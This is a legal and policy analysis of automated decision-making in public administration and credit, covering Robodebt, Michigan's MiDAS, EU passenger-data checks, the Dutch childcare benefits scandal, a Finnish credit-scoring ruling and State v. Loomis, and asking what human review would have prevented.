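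The two sides had agreed on the orders, so no judge had to decide between competing arguments, but the agreed fault is clear. Under Australian social security law, a person owes a debt only if she was not entitled to the payment, so an officer needs evidence of that before demanding money. The average did not provide that evidence, and the demand would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had calculated the average by hand.

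Amato's lawyers also argued that the program reversed the burden of proof, because recipients had to prove what they had earned years earlier or pay. This seems to be an objection to error as well as process. The department only needed Amato to prove her earnings because it had collected no proper evidence itself, and once it collected that evidence, the debt disappeared within weeks.

### Which Robodebt victims could claim

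A class action on behalf of about 648,000 people began in the same month as the Amato orders and settled a year later. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved the settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected some $751 million of it. The government had already promised to cancel these debts and refund the money, and the settlement added $112 million, including legal costs.

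Justice Murphy called the affair "a shameful chapter" and "a massive failure of public administration". By May 2017 a tribunal that reviews government decisions had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the government neither appealed to a court nor changed its method. Each ruling corrected one person's debt and left the rule in force for everyone else, which is the usual weakness of individual appeals against an error in a rule.

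The distribution of the settlement money shows that the legal wrong was the inaccurate calculation of debts, not pursuit by Robodebt itself. People received a share if their debts rested on averaged income and they had paid at least part of them. About 202,000 people received nothing, largely because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Their lawyers argued that these debts were tainted because the same system had sent the same letters, but Murphy thought they would probably lose at trial.

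However, the court's declarations also concern the method. A debt based solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned steadily, was invalid even if she had been overpaid. The government maintained that four of the six people who brought the case did owe money.

This objection seems to be more about error than process, although it concerns how the state proves its claims. The remedy was better evidence, which software can collect, and a hearing or a set of reasons would not have made the average any more informative.

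Evidence need not be perfect, either. In 2025 the full Federal Court of Australia heard the case of a man who had reported his net pay instead of his gross pay. Records showing in which of two benefit fortnights he had earned some of the money no longer existed. The judges held that he still owed a debt, because the law did not let officials ignore income that they knew he had received.

#### The inquiry and the second settlement

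In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its overview, as barnoldlaw reproduces it, also criticises the procedure. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of the people the online version had dealt with.

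The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations on automated decisions, asking for a clear path to review, a plain explanation of how the process works, rules that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit such systems. It did not ask in either recommendation for a person to make the decisions.

The inquiry also made public many documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In 2014, lawyers inside the social services department had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Murphy had found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up". In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of six people referred by the inquiry had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department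 while officials were preparing the proposal in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation of the scheme.

Two members of the class used the new documents to challenge the 2021 settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, decided on 23 June 2026, Beach (2026) set aside the earlier approval and approved a new settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation.

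People from whom the government collected unlawful debts can take $1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who became mentally ill as a result can claim. People whose debts the department calculated entirely from their own payslips are again excluded.

The much larger sum reflects an added complaint. In 2019 Amato complained that the government had demanded money she did not owe. By 2026 the class also complained that senior officials had known the method was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. Only people can commit that wrong, so the automated calculation gave the officials no defence.

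### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, the US state of Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a program to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. It could accuse a claimant, find against her and start collecting money without any employee taking part.

MiDAS compared claims with employers' records. One of its methods, "income spreading", divided a quarter's earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings. Someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for seven appeared to have hidden income. The program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used, and treated no reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Small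 mismatches could lead to ruinous debts, as they did for Dutch parents who received childcare benefits.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement and reversed 20,965 of them, about 93 per cent. It found that about 44 per cent of the findings in which employees had taken some part were wrong. Those cases may have differed in other ways, so the lower error rate does not prove that the employees prevented errors.

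Some of these errors came from incorrect employer records, a data error, and others from income spreading, a rule error. The program also treated a mismatch or silence as dishonesty, although fraud requires intent. Some people cleared of fraud may therefore have been overpaid by mistake.

#### Why the lawsuits were about notice

A state does not violate the American guarantee of due process merely by reaching a wrong result, so even an error rate of 93 per cent does not prove a violation on its own. Claimants have to show that the state took something from them without fair notice and a fair chance to respond.

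Grant Bauserman was the lead plaintiff in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The agency took his tax refunds after a fraud finding that it later declared void. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court considered whether he had met a six-month deadline for giving notice of his claim. The agency counted from the fraud finding, but the court counted from the day the state took his money, because he alleged a loss of property without due process and had lost no property before then. In July 2022 the court held by four votes to three that such claimants could seek damages from the state under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed that October to pay $20 million.

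In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, another group of claimants sued agency officials and the companies that had worked on the program. In January 2019 a federal appeals court allowed the due process claim against the officials to go ahead. According to the complaint, the questionnaires did not tell people what they were suspected of, and some claimants learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed. The court was deciding whether the officials were immune from the lawsuit, so it took these allegations as true.

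So the courts treated the lack of notice as the wrong. The errors still mattered, because under the US Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), how much procedure someone is owed depends partly on the risk of a mistaken decision and the chance that more procedure would prevent it. When most accusations are false, a letter that states the accusation and reaches the right person can prevent many mistaken decisions.

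Another Supreme Court case, *Carey v Piphus* (1978), limits what the claim would have been worth if MiDAS had been accurate. Two Chicago pupils had been suspended from school without a proper hearing. The Court held that if the suspensions were justified, the pupils could recover no more than one dollar unless they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself harmed them. On that approach, a claimant who had committed fraud and received no notice would still have a valid claim, but hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to bring it.

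### Air passengers and the human check

In Australia and Michigan, the state collected money based on wrong results. EU rules on air passengers require a person to check an automated match before anyone acts on it, and the Court of Justice has explained why.

Airlines record details of each booking, such as the itinerary, means of payment and luggage. Under a 2016 directive, a special unit in each member state compares these records with police databases and with criteria set in advance, such as a travel pattern typical of drug couriers. If a passenger matches, the unit may pass her details to the police or another authority.

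The Court first dealt with automated checks of passenger data in Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, on a planned agreement to send such data to Canada. It held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted. It observed that the checks use unverified data and preset models, and so necessarily have some margin of error. For that reason, it required officials to re-examine each positive result individually, by non-automated means, before taking any measure against the passenger.

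In June 2022 the Court ruled on *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights organisation's challenge to Belgium's law on passenger data. It said human review had shown that at least five of every six people identified by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the checks picked out 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11 per cent. At those rates, the software would flag 5,900 of every million passengers, and staff would drop about 4,800 of them.

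Well-made software can produce such figures. Suppose 100 of the million passengers are involved in serious crime, and a program finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 200 of the rest. It classifies about 99.5 per cent of passengers correctly, yet produces about 5,000 false matches and only 90 true ones. Any search for something rare has this problem, which better data can reduce but not eliminate.

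MiDAS's share of false accusations was not much worse than that of the passenger checks. The important difference is that an official reviewed flagged passengers, while flagged claimants in Michigan faced a penalty.

#### What the reviewer is for

The Court's instructions for the review resemble rules for quality control. States must give staff clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound, and staff must check that the automated processing does not discriminate. If the reviewer and the program disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The directive allows a unit to store a false match so that the program does not produce it again. Whether reviewers working under these rules catch the errors is an empirical question.

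The passenger usually doesn't know about the match or the review. Nobody hears her side, and the official who clears her sees only a file, so the review does nothing for someone who wants reasons or a hearing, and little for someone who believes she is owed another person's attention. The review makes sense as a way to remove false matches, and the Court's stated reason for it would no longer apply if the program made none.

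The directive forbids authorities to take a decision that seriously affects someone solely because of automated processing, with no exception for reliable programs. That rule supports the objection to who decides, although legislators may have adopted it because they expected mistakes.

The Court also excluded self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned in part that it might be impossible to explain why such a program had produced a match, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. This concern would remain even if the results were more accurate.

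The organisation that brought the case objected to the mass collection of data about people whom nobody suspected of anything. Greater accuracy would not have met that objection, because even a program that made no errors would have needed every passenger's records. The Court restricted the system on this ground too. States may not keep every passenger's data for the full five years that the directive allowed, and they may not monitor all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat.

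## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used software to look for errors and fraud in childcare benefit claims, and officials checked what it flagged. The administration still falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, most of them on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

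Many accounts blame an algorithm, which was one of three things that harmed these parents. The algorithm was a risk model that selected applications for extra checks, partly by whether the applicant was Dutch. Fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency. Finally, under an "all-or-nothing" rule, a parent with a small gap in her records had to repay a full year's benefit.

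Childcare benefit covers part of what working parents pay a nursery or childminder. In 2019 it paid on average €4,700 of a €6,500 bill, and parents had to pay the rest. The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. The office began systematic checks only after 2009, so parents could receive repayment demands for several past years at once.

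### How a small gap cost a full year's benefit

The childcare law required parents to pay their own share and to have a valid contract with a childminder, but did not specify what should happen if they failed to. The benefits office took the strictest view, that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of a year's childcare costs had no right to any benefit for that year.

The Council of State (Raad van State), the highest Dutch court for most disputes with the government, describes one family's case in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own role.

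| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit the parents received | €15,937 | €15,937 |
| Part they could not account for | €2,174.30 (14%) | €8,016 (50%) |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €15,937 | €15,937 |
| Repayment of the unexplained part only | €2,174.30 | €8,016 |

Under the rule, the parents owed €31,874 for the two years, although they could account for more than two-thirds of it. The gap in 2015 was large, and few people would object to a substantial repayment for that year. But the rule treated both years alike and would have treated a gap of €200 the same way.

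In 2019, the finance ministry adopted a method that recalculates the benefit from the costs a parent did pay. The government gazette, Staatscourant (2019), gives the example of a nursery that charges €10,000 for the year. The parent receives €9,000 in benefit but pays the nursery only €9,500. Her benefit covers 90 per cent of the costs, so she is entitled to €8,550 and repays €450. Under the old rule, she would have repaid all €9,000 because she was €500 short.

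The benefits office defended the rule in court as a deterrent. It argued that if it reclaimed only the missing contribution, parents would have no financial reason to pay it, since the office caught few of those who didn't. That argument supports some penalty, but not one based on how much benefit a parent received, regardless of how much she failed to pay.

### The investigation of a childminding agency

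The best-known group investigation, which a childcare benefit fraud team named "Hawaï", concerned Dadim, a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The Dutch national ombudsman found in *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* (2017) that the benefits office decided in mid-July 2014 to end the benefit of about 232 families who used the agency. The office informed the parents by letter and only then asked them for evidence. In August it confirmed the decision for nearly all of them, and in the autumn it reclaimed what it had paid them since January.

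The office did not tell the parents which documents it needed, according to the tax publisher Nextens. In February 2015 the investigators concluded that the agency was not a fraud case, but some parents were still in court four years later. In one of those cases, the office had refused a parent's benefit for all of 2013 because of a difference of €115. A district court sided with the office, but the Council of State overturned that ruling in April 2019, holding that a shortfall can be too small to justify reclaiming everything. The government told the lower house of parliament that the legal assessment could be complicated (Tweede Kamer, 2019).

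Officials chose the agency, decided to stop the payments and judged the evidence. The parents lacked a fair procedure, since the office acted on its suspicion before hearing them. The Council of State ruled in March 2017 that the office had acted carelessly and had broken the rules on suspending payments. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, then wrote a memo recommending compensation. The accountancy firm PwC later established that the administration had done nothing with it.

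### What the reviewing officials could see

The risk model scored childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. It was self-learning, and one of its categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", as DutchNews.nl (2021) reported. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for a manual check.

The official had the application and could ask the parent for contracts, invoices and bank statements. But according to Amnesty International, officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. An official therefore knew that a parent had a high risk score, but not whether this was because of her income, an unusual number of childcare hours or her nationality.

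An official can check whether a parent paid her childminder without knowing why her file was selected. But the discrimination lay in the choice of whom to check, and checking each file correctly does not remove it.

In a hypothetical example, the office receives 1,000 applications from Dutch parents and 1,000 from parents of other nationalities, and 200 in each group have a small gap in their records. The model sends officials 100 files from the Dutch group and 200 from the other. The officials check every file correctly and find 20 gaps among the Dutch parents and 40 among the others. All 60 repayment orders are correct under the all-or-nothing rule, but parents without Dutch nationality lose a year's benefit twice as often for the same kind of gap. Officials who handle individual files cannot see this disparity, even with plenty of time and full authority.

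The real difference was similar in size. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the tax administration was on average up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for supervision. That figure includes selections the model did not make, and it concerns descent rather than nationality.

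Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. Without the model, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents whom the office picked at random.

### The Council of State's change of course

Parents could object to the benefits office, then go to a district court and finally appeal to the Council of State. The Council received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit between 2008 and 2020. About 1,000 of its judgments concerned parents whose entitlement the office had cut to zero, and more than sixty judges took part in these cases. Judges with legal training, independence and time repeatedly reviewed the rule behind these cuts and upheld it from 2011 until October 2019.

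The rule did not look unreasonable in the first cases. In one, the parents could account for only about €1,600 of some €60,000. The judges also gave weight to the fight against fraud and to parliament's deliberate choice to leave a hardship clause out of the law. When the government proposed the law, the Council's own advisory division had warned that such a large scheme needed one.

From late 2012 the judges regularly saw parents who could prove most of their payments, but they kept the rule. The district court in Rotterdam had begun to reduce repayments in proportion to the shortfall, and it wrote to the Council to explain why. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014. The Council did not change its approach and never replied.

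The Council's judges debated the rule again in 2014 and 2016. Some judges and legal staff later recalled that colleagues had stressed the need for consistent rulings and that it was hard to express unease about particular results. From 2015 the judges steered about 100 cases towards settlements, which helped those parents. But the Council kept no record of the settlements and did not tell the lower courts about them. Its review concludes that they probably delayed a change to the rule. Individual rulings against Robodebt had the same weakness.

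The judges also lacked information, as did the officials who received a risk score without reasons. When the judges asked what a repayment would do to a family, the office's representatives always answered that parents could pay according to their means for 24 months, after which the office would not collect the rest, unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. They did not mention that the office ignored certain debts when it calculated those means. A different court handled disputes over debt collection, so the Council's judges rarely saw what happened to the families.

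On 23 October 2019 the Council abandoned the rule in two judgments, one of which concerned the family with €15,937 a year. From then on, the office had to weigh the parents' interests and keep the consequences proportionate, even if the parents had paid only part of the costs.

In the other case, on which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) published a commentary, the benefits office demanded €34,566 under the old rule from a mother of five on a minimum income. It did so in 2011, after she failed to answer its requests for information about her childcare costs. Two people at her childminding agency had applied in her name and had the money paid into the agency's account, though hardly any childcare took place. A criminal court convicted both of them. The office nevertheless rejected her objection in March 2017 because an applicant remains responsible for her application. The Council called full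 recovery from a victim of the crime disproportionate and gave the office 26 weeks to decide again.

Article 26 of the general benefits act still provided that a parent owes the amount to be recovered "in its entirety", but the judges now held that the office did not have to claim all of it. In its 2021 review, the Council admitted that it could and should have adopted this reading earlier, and apologised to parents. It still considers the strict approach appropriate for parents who could account for nothing.

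The Council upheld an objection to harshness, which does not fit neatly under who decides, process or accuracy. As long as the courts upheld the rule, a repayment order for €15,937 was correct in law, and software with fewer errors would only have applied the rule more reliably. After October 2019 the same order was wrong. The office and the judges had misinterpreted the law, and most reviewers repeated the mistake for eight years.

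### The inquiry and the fines

A committee of the lower house questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its findings on 17 December 2020 in *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020). Five days later, the state secretaries for finance and for social affairs (2020) summarised the findings for parliament, reporting that many parents never stood a chance and that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the benefits office, the legislature and the courts, all of which had acted through people. It criticised the harsh rules and parents' inability to defend themselves.

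The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration twice over its use of personal data. The first fine, €2.75 million in 2021, concerned childcare benefit. The second, €3.7 million in 2022, concerned the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV), a blacklist on which staff recorded suspected and established fraud.

| Fine | Breach | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Keeping data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants | €750,000 |
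| 2021 | Using nationality in the risk model | €1,000,000 |
| 2021 | Using nationality to search for organised fraud | €1,000,000 |
| 2022 | Running the blacklist without a legal basis | €1,000,000 |
| 2022 | Not defining the purpose of the blacklist in advance | €750,000 |
| 2022 | Keeping incorrect and outdated data on it | €750,000 |
| 2022 | Securing it poorly | €500,000 |
| 2022 | Asking the internal privacy officer too late for advice on its risks | €450,000 |
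| 2022 | Keeping the data far too long | €250,000 |

The IT magazine Computable reports that the tax administration should have deleted the data on second nationality in January 2014, because second nationality has no bearing on a benefits application. The Dutch data protection authority called the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", as translated in IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

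The blacklist covered taxes as well as benefits. It listed at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners between November 2013 and February 2020, and staff consulted it when they assessed benefit applications and built risk models. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told Computable that people had often been listed wrongly.

None of the nine breaches involves Article 22. Four concern discrimination or the lack of a legal basis, and one concerns accuracy. The other four concern the blacklist's undefined purpose, its poor security, the late request for advice and how long the administration kept the data. A human decision on every application would not have remedied any of them. The fine for the search for organised fraud also shows that nationality played a part outside the model.

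Amnesty International's main demand was similarly a ban on using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores for detecting crime and fraud. It also objected to the model's secrecy, which kept both officials and parents from learning the reasons for a score.

In August 2025 the data protection authority urgently asked the tax administration for a plan to test its automated selection tools against Article 22 and other rules (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). After the SCHUFA judgment, selecting someone for a check might itself count as an automated decision if the selection largely determines what happens next and seriously affects the person.

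### Compensation in 2026

The state now compensates parents under a special law. It has assessed nearly all of their claims in full, according to the government's half-yearly report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026). Many parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment are still waiting for additional compensation.

These parents can enter their losses in an online portal, MijnHerstel, and may receive an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out an amount and takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose the foundation. SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra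 Palmen, whose memo the tax administration ignored in 2017, is now the state secretary responsible and has set up a task force to speed up the process.

The parents' choice of the slower route is some evidence that they value a person's attention, but they may also expect more money or find the portal difficult.

The newspaper NRC found that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more in compensation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Staff had warned about this for years, but senior officials and politicians ignored them. The extra cases delayed help for the parents whom the state had wronged. The ministry will not reclaim the money. Amnesty International's figure of tens of thousands of falsely accused parents dates from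 before this finding and may be too high.

In October the government sent parliament a bill that clarifies the steps, deadlines and support for parents who receive help from their municipality (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

In November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one mother. Over eight years, the office had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her, and the family had lost its home twice (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The mother received nearly €200,000 in compensation and had to spend all of it on her debts. Her children had received €6,000 to €8,000 each.

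The court reasoned that the rules on recovering benefits protect the parent who applied, not her children. But it found that the state could have foreseen what years of repayments would do to the family, and that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child required it to take the children's interests into account, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The judges stressed that the case was exceptional even within the scandal. They urged both sides to settle and have not yet set the damages.

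### What human review would have prevented

A right to a human decision would have had little effect on the group investigations, because people made those decisions. The families in Eindhoven needed the office to tell them what it suspected and which documents it lacked, and to wait for their answers before stopping the payments.

Whether a right to a human decision would have helped against the risk model depends on what the right includes. An official already checked each selected file, so the administration could have argued that no decision was solely automated. If the law had also required the model to give reasons for its scores, some officials would have seen that a parent's nationality had raised her score, and one of them might have protested. But other staff were using nationality in their own searches, so many might have seen nothing wrong with it. Comparing the selections across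 thousands of applications would have revealed the pattern more reliably. Research on reviewers gives further reasons to doubt that checking individual files would have been enough.

The all-or-nothing rule is the most difficult part because, under the interpretation the courts upheld, no official could legally reclaim less than the full amount. No review could therefore have been meaningful. Even a reviewer who knew everything about the family with the €2,174.30 gap would have had to demand €15,937.

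Defenders of the right can reply that the officials made no real decisions, since the rule left them nothing to judge, and that a right worth having would include some discretion. The scandal offers evidence for this, as the Rotterdam judges reduced repayments years before the Council did, and the settlements spared about 100 parents the worst. But the fraud team also had discretion, and used it to cut off 232 families on a suspicion that proved unfounded. The Council had also defended the strict rule partly because it treated all parents equally, which discretion would not have guaranteed.

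The two cases of October 2019 differ in how much human judgement the parents needed. The family with the unexplained payments needed a better rule, and the ministry's new method is simple arithmetic that software can do for every parent. The mother of five needed somebody to notice that she had never received the money, that the people who took it had been convicted and that hardly any childcare had taken place. No rule then in force covered her situation. An official read her objection but rejected it because he believed the law gave him no choice.

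## Being judged by how similar people behaved

The Dutch mother of five lost her objection because an official applied a general rule and gave no weight to what had happened to her. Applicants for credit make a related complaint about scores. Suppose a lender's software correctly estimates that 15 of every 100 people like a certain applicant fail to pay. The lender explains the estimate to her in full, and a loan officer considers it and signs the refusal. She can still object that she has never missed a payment, and that the lender refused her because of how other people behaved.

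*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) reports interviews in which lay people objected to being judged by how similar people behaved. Some participants wondered how many past customers the software had drawn on, a worry that better data could settle. Many others rejected making statistical inferences about people at all. One said it was unfair to compare a man with others because "he isn't the same person".

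### A Finnish lender that ignored income

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him that it did not have to justify its decision. It then said it had used a scoring service that did not consider individual applicants' creditworthiness, and conceded that this might seem unfair.

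The man had no payment defaults in the company's records or in the credit register, so the system scored him on his gender, age, first language and place of residence. It awarded points according to the percentage of each group that had a poor credit history. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The company did not ask about his income or look into his finances.

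Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman brought the case before the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018 the tribunal found that Svea Ekonomi had discriminated against him on several grounds at once, and prohibited the practice. It also set a conditional fine of €100,000, payable if the company did not change its policy within six months, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. The company announced an appeal but never filed one.

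Finnish law permits different treatment if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable objective and uses proportionate means. The company relied on this defence, and the tribunal agreed that assessing creditworthiness was an acceptable objective. But it defined creditworthiness as a matter of the individual's own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets. As Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, the tribunal held that a lender may not rely solely on a model built from "the behaviour and characteristics of others". It then examined the four traits:

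| Trait | The tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Gender | EU law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | Its use separates people along ethnic lines without an acceptable justification |
| Place of residence | The company had not shown that figures for an area prove anything about one resident's ability to repay |
| Age | It may be relevant when a lender assesses young people, but was not legitimate here |

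The ruling combines two complaints, that the company judged the man by other people's conduct and that it grouped him by legally protected traits. Ombudsman Kirsi Pimiä stressed the second, telling the news outlet MTV Uutiset that asking for an applicant's gender was not a problem in itself, but that a decision should not rest mainly on protected traits.

An example from Sargeant and Magnusson separates the two. A lender that rejects someone for owning an Android phone judges that person by how other Android owners repay, just as Svea Ekonomi judged the Finnish man by other men. British law would allow the lender to do this because spending habits and income are not protected characteristics. The Finnish statute also covers "other personal characteristics", so a Finnish tribunal might rule differently.

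The tribunal did not ask for a human decision, and software that considered the man's income and debts would have met its definition of creditworthiness. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman ruled similarly in 2019, after another complaint about the company's automated credit decisions. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), he rejected a fixed upper age limit because age alone does not show whether someone can or will pay. He classed the service as automated decision-making needed for a contract under Article 22. He ordered the company to change how it assessed applicants and to explain its logic, but not to put staff in charge.

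### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, Northpointe's program that uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to estimate the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison, plus two and a half for violating parole, as ProPublica reported.

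Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process because Northpointe kept its method secret, the program took gender into account, and it infringed his right to an individualised sentence, based on the charges and his own character. Wisconsin's courts had long recognised that right. Northpointe's guide for practitioners supported this last argument, because it described risk assessment as predicting the behaviour of groups. The state's corrections department also acknowledged that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even without a violent offence.

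The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in July 2016. Its opinion, published by FindLaw as *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, accepts that letting a score determine the sentence would raise constitutional problems, but his claim failed because the score was only one consideration. The court reasoned that more information helps a judge to individualise a sentence, and it expected judges to use their discretion when a score did not fit the defendant. The department predicted that its staff would disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases.

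The trial judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if nobody had mentioned the program. The judge's assurance is weak evidence, because people can't easily tell how much a number influenced them. He also gave it when an appeal was already taking shape, and he had earlier cited the tools as a reason to call Loomis an "extremely high risk".

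The court limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not determine whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score has to list these limits and five warnings:

| Warning to the sentencing judge | What it concerns |
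|---|---|
| Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and computes scores | Process |
| The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual | Judgement by other people's conduct |
| Some studies question whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high risk | Accuracy and discrimination |
| The program uses a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring | Accuracy |
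| Northpointe developed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing | Fitness for the purpose |

The law review article *Algorithmic Injustice* objects that the court offered only warning labels. The second warning, for example, is that the score does not identify Loomis as dangerous, but a judge who believes this still has to decide how much weight to give a "high" score. One concurring judge tried to help by distinguishing considering a score, which is permissible, from relying on it, which is not. That line is hard to draw because any judge who considers a score gives it some weight.

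The Wisconsin court disagreed with the Finnish tribunal about gender. It held that a tool that ignores gender would misclassify both men and women, so including gender promotes accuracy and benefits defendants. Loomis had cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer. The state had statistics on young men's drinking, but the justices refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups justify the law. But *Craig* concerned equal protection, and Loomis had brought only a due process claim. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers may not charge men and women different premiums, even if the statistics support it.

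### The argument for individual assessment

The idea behind these claims is old. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces it to Aristotle's remark that it is impossible to pronounce rightly about some human behaviour in general terms. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls it "particularised" justice. The argument can run as follows:

1. People who share someone's traits may act differently from her.
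2. A score computed only from shared traits describes how those people acted, and nothing that she has done.
3. Nobody should suffer a serious disadvantage because of how other people acted.
4. Evidence about her own conduct and means is often available at reasonable cost.
5. A decision-maker who could use that evidence but relies on the score alone therefore wrongs her, even if the score is accurate for the group.

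The second premise fits the Finnish score but not COMPAS. Loomis's report used his own record, including 12 arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Data on other offenders determined only how much those facts counted. If the argument also ruled out weighting facts by how other people behaved, it would rule out nearly every prediction. The Finnish tribunal wanted lenders to look at income, debts and the type of employment contract, but a lender knows how much a permanent contract matters partly from earlier borrowers. The argument can be defended only as a claim about which facts a decision-maker uses.

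The third premise is the most open to dispute. A lender who refuses credit is declining a risk, as insurers do, and is not blaming the applicant for anyone's defaults. But punishment expresses blame, and the Wisconsin court itself quoted scholars who warn against using predictions to give offenders "more time than they morally deserve". The argument is therefore stronger against a prison term than against a refused purchase on credit.

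The fourth premise makes the duty depend on how burdensome it is to meet. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) attributes a similar limit to Eidelson, who holds that relying heavily on statistics can fail to treat people as individuals, at least where there is reasonable counter-evidence. Checking a buyer's finances for a small online purchase was harder in 2015 than it is now that Finnish lenders can consult a Positive Credit Register, which shows an applicant's income over the past 12 months.

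### Whether human judges also reason from groups

A loan officer who trusts a payslip is also generalising. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), which draws on Schauer, suggests that people who object to generalisation may in fact be objecting to imprecise generalisation. If so, their complaint is about accuracy, and a model with more detailed data would address it.

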